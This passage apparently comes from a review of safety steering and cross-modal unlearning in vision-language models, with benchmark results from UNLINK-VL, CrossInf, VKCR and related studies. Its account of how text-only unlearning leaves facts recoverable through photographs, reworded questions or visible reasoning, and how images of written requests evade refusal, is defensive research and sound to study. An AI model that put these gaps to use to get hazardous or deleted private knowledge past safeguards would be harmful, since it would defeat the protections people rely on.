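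Xiao and colleagues' method, SRT, starts with the vector that shows the largest difference and trains it further while leaving the model unchanged. The training preserves the vector's effect on dangerous requests and penalises any change in how the model answers ordinary ones. They report that this improved safety on several tests while preserving usefulness. Unlike MARS, SRT needs examples of dangerous combinations of image and text, which are hard to collect.

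Refusing isn't always the right response. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpers Become Hazards*, collected 2,013 everyday questions with real photographs, such as a request for directions next to a picture of a flooded road. The text alone never reveals the risk. For the unsafe cases, a response counts as correct only if it identifies and explains the danger, so a bare refusal counts as wrong.

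The best of 18 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 57.2% of the unsafe cases right, and the average was 30.65%. The same models answered between 89% and nearly 100% of the safe questions without refusing, so excessive caution wasn't the main problem. Newer models may do better, since all of these date from 2025 or earlier. Some questions test factual knowledge, such as whether ibuprofen helps with insomnia, so not every failure comes from a poor connection between image and text. A vector that only makes a model refuse more often couldn't fix these failures, because a refusal wouldn't tell the person asking for directions about the flood.

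### Relying on shared directions or treating each format separately

The main argument for shared directions is that developers can use data they already have. They can easily write dangerous requests, but dangerous videos are hard to collect and unpleasant to handle. When developers add a new format, they already have the directions found in text, even if nobody has collected safety data for that format. The emotion experiments show that a text vector can work about as well on pictures as one made from pictures, and MARS shows that a refusal direction can help with video. Zeng and colleagues therefore hope that a safety correction found in one format will carry over to others in models that use the same weights for text and images.

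The results also show why a developer can't assume that a steering vector found in text will work on images. In UniAR, the vector for happiness transferred in both directions, the one for size mostly in one, and the one for left and right in neither. The experiments didn't cover refusal. The best layer and strength varied between models, and the cosine similarity between text and image vectors didn't reliably predict success. A vector that passes every text test could therefore fail on images, and people can craft inputs that exploit such gaps.

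Training each format separately can address failures that don't appear in text. For example, a model can learn that a harmless question and an ordinary photograph together sometimes make a dangerous request, a combination that a text direction doesn't contain. But the model may learn the training examples without learning the general rule. Lou and colleagues found that safety instructions and training methods that worked well on an earlier, smaller test helped little on their test of everyday questions.

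Developers can combine the two approaches, since adding a direction from text to a model that has also had image training takes little work. They still need tests in each format to set the threshold and strength of the steering. Those tests should include harmless pictures that resemble dangerous ones, to reveal false refusals, and image-text pairs that are dangerous only in combination, to reveal missed risks. Unlike unlearning, steering leaves the model's knowledge in place, so a request that gets past the steering can still produce a dangerous answer.

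## Whether removing knowledge in one format removes it in another

In unlearning, a developer changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer shows specified knowledge, such as a private detail or instructions for making a weapon. This is meant to remove the knowledge, whereas refusal only withholds it. In a vision-language model, a user can often reach the same fact in two ways. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Taylor Swift's birthplace, West Reading in Pennsylvania. One question gives her name and asks where she was born. Another shows her photograph and asks where the person in it was born. A model that has unlearned the answer to one question may still answer the other.

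A model could fail on the photograph because it has lost the fact, or because the photograph no longer leads to the fact. The two cases leave different traces:

| Change to the model | Name only | Photograph only | Photograph and name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact deleted | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Route from the photograph cut | right | wrong | right |
| Route from the name cut | wrong | right | right |

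Wrong answers alone can't prove that the fact is gone, because a model that still has the fact but has learned never to state it would also get all three questions wrong.

### Training a model to forget

The surest way to remove the influence of some data is to train a new model without it, but this is usually too expensive. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, use such a model as the standard that unlearning should match. In practice, developers adjust the existing weights $\theta$ to minimise

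$$J(\theta)=F_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda F_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term falls as the model stops giving the unwanted answers, and the second stays low if the model keeps its other abilities. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The simplest forget term reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the unwanted answer, a method called gradient ascent. The loss is 0.1 when the answer has a probability of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.01, and 9.2 at 0.0001. Because the loss has no upper limit, the forget term keeps pushing the model to change long after it has stopped giving the answer, even if the changes damage everything else.

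*OFFSIDE* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning false rumours, found that unlearning with text alone didn't erase the targeted knowledge from models' answers about images, although an earlier benchmark had suggested that it did. *OFFSIDE* attributes the difference to a general collapse of the models in the earlier tests, since a model that can no longer answer anything also seems to have forgotten the target. Researchers therefore have to measure what the model keeps as well as what it forgets.

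### People learned from descriptions or pictures

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people so that they could control how a model learned facts about them. Each person had a name, a three-digit favourite number and visible features such as hair, clothes and background. The researchers generated pictures and descriptions of each person, then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the person's name from either pictures or descriptions, but not both. They tested it on new pictures and descriptions.

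In one group of models, which also learned the favourite numbers, those trained on descriptions named every person from a new description but only about 35% of them from a picture. Those trained on pictures named every person from a new picture and 62% to 68% of them from a description. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time, so much of the knowledge transferred between formats, and more transferred from pictures to text than from text to pictures. Larger models and more varied examples raised accuracy in both formats but barely changed the relation between the two. Adding captioned pictures of similar invented people improved the transfer, but adding captioned photographs from COCO didn't.

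To unlearn the names, the researchers continued training with a different name for each person and measured how far accuracy on the original names fell. They had tried gradient ascent, but it was hard to tune and badly damaged the model. They tested all four combinations:

| Model learned from | New names came with | Where the old names faded |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Descriptions | Both formats, to a similar degree |
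| Pictures | Pictures | Both formats, to a similar degree |
| Pictures | Descriptions | Mostly descriptions |
| Descriptions | Pictures | Mostly pictures |

Unlearning carried over well to the other format when it used the one in which the model had first learned the name, but a developer who receives a deletion request often won't know which format that was. The experiment replaced everyone's name with a new one, which may hide the old name without removing it. It also left no separate group for measuring what the model retained.

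### Real people and places

UNLINK-VL, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, uses facts that models learned in their original training. It covers 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that two families of models could recognise both by name and by photograph. The researchers used one photograph of each subject for unlearning and a different one for testing, so a model couldn't pass just by forgetting a particular image.

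They compared four methods, including gradient ascent and DPO, which trains the model to prefer a false version of the fact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B after the other two, NPO and refusal training. NPO lowers the probability of the true statement without supplying a replacement, and refusal training trains the model to answer "I don't know". Here, NPO could change all the model's weights, while refusal training changed only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. "Other facts" concern related subjects that the model should retain.

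| Unlearned with | Asked by | NPO: target facts | NPO: other facts | Refusal: target facts | Refusal: other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Name | 85.1 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Nothing | Photograph | 82.6 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 80.8 |
| Text | Name | 49.8 | 67.4 | 63.8 | 75.4 |
| Text | Photograph | 71.0 | 68.9 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| Photographs | Photograph | 45.2 | 66.1 | 60.5 | 76.2 |
| Photographs | Name | 62.9 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 78.3 |

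Forgetting was incomplete even in the format used for unlearning, and it was weaker in the other format. Liu and colleagues measured this gap relative to each format's original accuracy. It averaged 21.2 percentage points when unlearning used text and testing used photographs, and 12.2 when unlearning used photographs and testing used names. They conclude that unlearning with images transfers better. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B showed the same pattern.

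After text unlearning with NPO, accuracy on photographs fell by 11.6 points for the target facts and 11.9 points for the retained facts, so the apparent transfer may just be general damage. Across all four methods, whether they changed all the weights or used LoRA, text unlearning lowered accuracy on photographs by at most 2.6 points more for the target facts than for the retained facts. Photograph unlearning did transfer selectively to questions that gave names, where every method except gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points more for the target facts than for the retained facts. These differences are only a rough measure, because some of the damage to related subjects could itself be forgetting that spread too far.

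The model also recovered some facts when the researchers reworded the questions. After NPO with text, its accuracy by name rose from 49.8% to 55.6%.

### Harmful requests

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) found the opposite asymmetry for safety-relevant content in *One Modality to Forget Them All*. They trained three models to avoid harmful answers and give a fixed refusal instead. The training objective also included a term to preserve ordinary behaviour. The table shows percentages before and after unlearning. A response counts as "not refused" if it lacks a standard refusal phrase, and as "unsafe" if the classifier Llama Guard 4 flags it. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary questions in the format used for unlearning.

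| Model | Unlearned with, tested on | Not refused | Unsafe | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Text, images | 85.6 to 0.9 | 33.8 to 0.4 | 10.5 to 8.5 |
| InstructBLIP | Text, images | 96.6 to 4.4 | 12.4 to 0.0 | 3.0 to 3.0 |
| IDEFICS | Text, images | 92.6 to 0.0 | 0.3 to 0.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Images, text | 73.6 to 40.3 | 36.1 to 13.9 | 75.9 to 75.3 |
| InstructBLIP | Images, text | 95.2 to 3.1 | 15.3 to 2.8 | 78.7 to 79.3 |
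| IDEFICS | Images, text | 100.0 to 31.9 | 31.9 to 9.7 | 23.7 to 11.5 |

The results may have reversed partly because one learned rule, to decline anything dangerous, could apply to requests in every format, whereas a model has to forget each birthplace separately. The evidence for strong transfer to images also lacks an important check. After text unlearning, the researchers tested ordinary abilities only on text questions, on which the models had scored 10.5% or less before unlearning. These tests would not have caught a model that had started refusing every image.

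The transfer also depended on the kind of image. The images in the table contain written requests from an existing attack collection. When the researchers made 90 new images of written requests in more varied styles, the models that had unlearned with text failed to refuse 58% to 69% of them, and Llama Guard flagged 16% to 39% of the responses as unsafe. The true share of harmful responses is uncertain because some unrefused responses were only repeated nonsense, while Llama Guard missed about half of the responses that people judged unsafe.

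To improve transfer, Balaji and colleagues developed CrossInf, which limits unlearning to the parts of the model most involved in both formats. For each small block of weights, such as one matrix in one layer, it computes how strongly the forget examples and a few examples in the other format would change the block. If the rows of $G_f$ and $G_o$ contain these strengths for the two sets and $C$ is a scaling matrix, the block's score is

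$$S=\sum_{i,j}\left|\left(G_o\,C^{-1}G_f^\top\right)_{ij}\right|.$$

The program then applies unlearning only to the highest-scoring blocks. The score counts only the size of the changes each example would make, so two examples that would push a block in opposite directions can still give it a high score.

When CrossInf used images for unlearning, LLaVA's unsafe responses to text fell from 13.9% to 1.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary image questions went from 75.3% to 74.4%. The text test had only 72 requests, so the number of unsafe responses fell from ten to one. The share of requests that LLaVA didn't refuse rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%, because many of its responses were loops such as "I don't know" repeated seven times.

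With CrossInf, IDEFICS went from 9.7% unsafe responses to none, and its accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 11.5% to 31.7%. But much of this improvement could be variation between training runs, because what appears to be the same standard unlearning without CrossInf gave 1.4% unsafe responses and 28.5% accuracy in another part of the study. For the images of written requests, the researchers report results from the block selection that did best for each model on that test. With the selection they used elsewhere, InstructBLIP failed to refuse 63.5% of the requests, compared with 57.7% without CrossInf, although Llama Guard flagged none of the responses.

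### Facts that remain in the reasoning

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer, and unlearning can remove a fact from the answer while leaving it in the reasoning. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found severe leaks of this kind with standard methods. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, had the narrower aim of stopping a particular image from leading to private facts while keeping the same facts available through text.

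The VKCR method lets the model reason about the image and finds the point just before the private fact appears. It then lowers the probability of the continuation that reveals the fact and raises the probability of one that keeps to permitted information. It confines these changes to parts of the model that respond to the link between the image and the fact.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 on invented profiles. The answer columns measure overlap with the reference answers, and the reasoning column measures how much the reasoning reveals.

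| Method | Target answers | Leakage in reasoning | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 98.9 | 68.9 |
| NPO | 54.5 | 86.9 | 51.4 |
| R²MU | 17.4 | 54.2 | 19.4 |
| VKCR | 31.3 | 35.3 | 59.4 |

R²MU, designed for reasoning models, suppressed the target answers most, but it also ruined the non-target answers, and the model's reasoning still leaked far more than its answers did. VKCR preserved most of the non-target answers, but its leakage score on classification questions was still 69.1. Several methods also led models to make up answers in place of the removed ones. On a second benchmark, one of these methods raised the score for unsupported claims from 36.5 to 57.3. Making up answers would lower the leakage score without making the model honest about what it doesn't know.

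A control on the second benchmark tested whether VKCR's edit was specific to the image. Leakage fell from 50.3 to 7.4 with the target image, but only from 22.5 to 19.0 with a mismatched one. The edit is clearly selective, but the model now leaks less when shown the right person than the wrong one. If it had simply lost the link between the image and the fact, leakage should be about the same in both cases. The model may instead have learned to avoid the fact when it recognises the image, and an outsider could use that avoidance to detect which facts someone had asked to remove. Li and colleagues claim only to have changed the model's behaviour, not to have erased an internal pathway.

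### Separate stores or several routes

Unlearning may fail to transfer between formats because the model stores what it knows about names and about photographs separately. *OFFSIDE* favours this explanation, and two of the combinations tested by Wen and colleagues fit it. Alternatively, both formats may draw on one store by different routes, with unlearning damaging only one route.

Independent evidence suggests that models have several routes to the facts they store. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) divides answering a question about a photograph into identifying the subject and then recalling the fact. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) found that most mistakes in such tasks came from misidentifying the subject. When the researchers supplied the name, the models answered most of the same questions correctly, so they had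 most of the facts but couldn't reach them from the image.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) proposes an explanation for why models like LLaVA recall facts less accurately from photographs than from text. Their language models use early layers to help recall facts, but the identity of the person in a photograph becomes clear only in later layers. Inserting the early layers' outputs from the text version of a question recovered 35% of the accuracy lost with photographs. Random insertions recovered 16%, so the mechanism probably accounts for only part of the loss.

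A model can also fail to connect two pieces of knowledge in the same format. Wen and colleagues trained a model to give a name from a description and a favourite number from a name. It did each task almost perfectly, but gave the right number from a description only 11% of the time. Both tasks used text, so this kind of failure can happen without a separate store for images.

The UNLINK-VL results are hard to explain if a model stores what it learns from text and images completely separately, because unlearning with photographs selectively weakened answers to questions that identified the subject by name. The asymmetry could arise if names and photographs reach a partly shared store by different routes. Training on text can succeed by changing how early layers process a name, which leaves the route from the photograph intact. Training on photographs never involves the name, so it has to change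 either how the model recognizes the subject or something later that both formats may use. This is a conjecture, since Liu and colleagues measured only answers, and a model could also hold several overlapping copies of a fact.

Researchers could test this by moving activations from the original model into the unlearned one. Suppose that after text unlearning, a model can't say where Taylor Swift was born when given her name, but still can when shown her photograph. Researchers could take the original model's activation for her name, from a layer where a probe can read who she is but not yet where she was born, and insert it at the same place in the unlearned model. If the model then answers correctly, the later layers still hold the fact, and unlearning damaged the earlier processing of her name. If it still fails, but the same procedure works for facts the model was meant to keep, the photograph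 probably relies on another copy of the fact.

Relearning would provide a second test. Researchers could make a model unlearn a set of facts in both formats, then reteach those facts by name only. If the model regains the ability to answer from photographs much faster than it gains that ability for new facts taught by name, the two formats probably share a store of knowledge that unlearning left partly intact.

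### Deletion requests and hazardous knowledge

A developer handling a deletion request first has to decide what the person wants removed. If the aim is to stop strangers from learning someone's details from a snapshot, it may be enough to stop the model from linking the person's image to those details, which keeps the same facts available for legitimate uses. But anyone who identifies the person by other means can still type the name and get the details. If the person wants the facts themselves removed, the developer needs to include names, several photographs, reworded questions and any visible reasoning in both the unlearning and the testing.

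Testing only by name can make the removal look much more complete than it is. After NPO with text, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 49.8% of the target questions when the subject was named but 71.0% when the subject was shown in a photograph, so someone who can use both formats could recover at least 71.0% of the facts.

Tests on invented people may also make removal look easier than it is. In *PULSE* (2025), unlearning facts that a model had recently learned through fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on a general test by at most about 10%, while unlearning facts from its original training reduced it by over 90%. UNLINK-VL found much smaller losses on general tests with LoRA, but those models still answered more than half of the target questions. Knowledge may also be harder to remove from larger models. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters still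 answered 21.8% of the target questions after NPO, and one with 13 billion answered 36.1%.

Removing hazardous knowledge in only one format achieves little, because an attacker can use any format that still works. Stronger removal can also damage answers to harmless questions. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that unlearning harmful content did this to some of LLaVA-1.5's answers, while leaving its scores on standard tests largely intact. With one common method, the quality score for the affected answers fell from 7.17 to 1.47. Developers therefore need to test harmless questions close to the removed subject, in every format the model accepts. If the knowledge can still be recovered in any of those formats, they still need to limit who can use the model and check its outputs.
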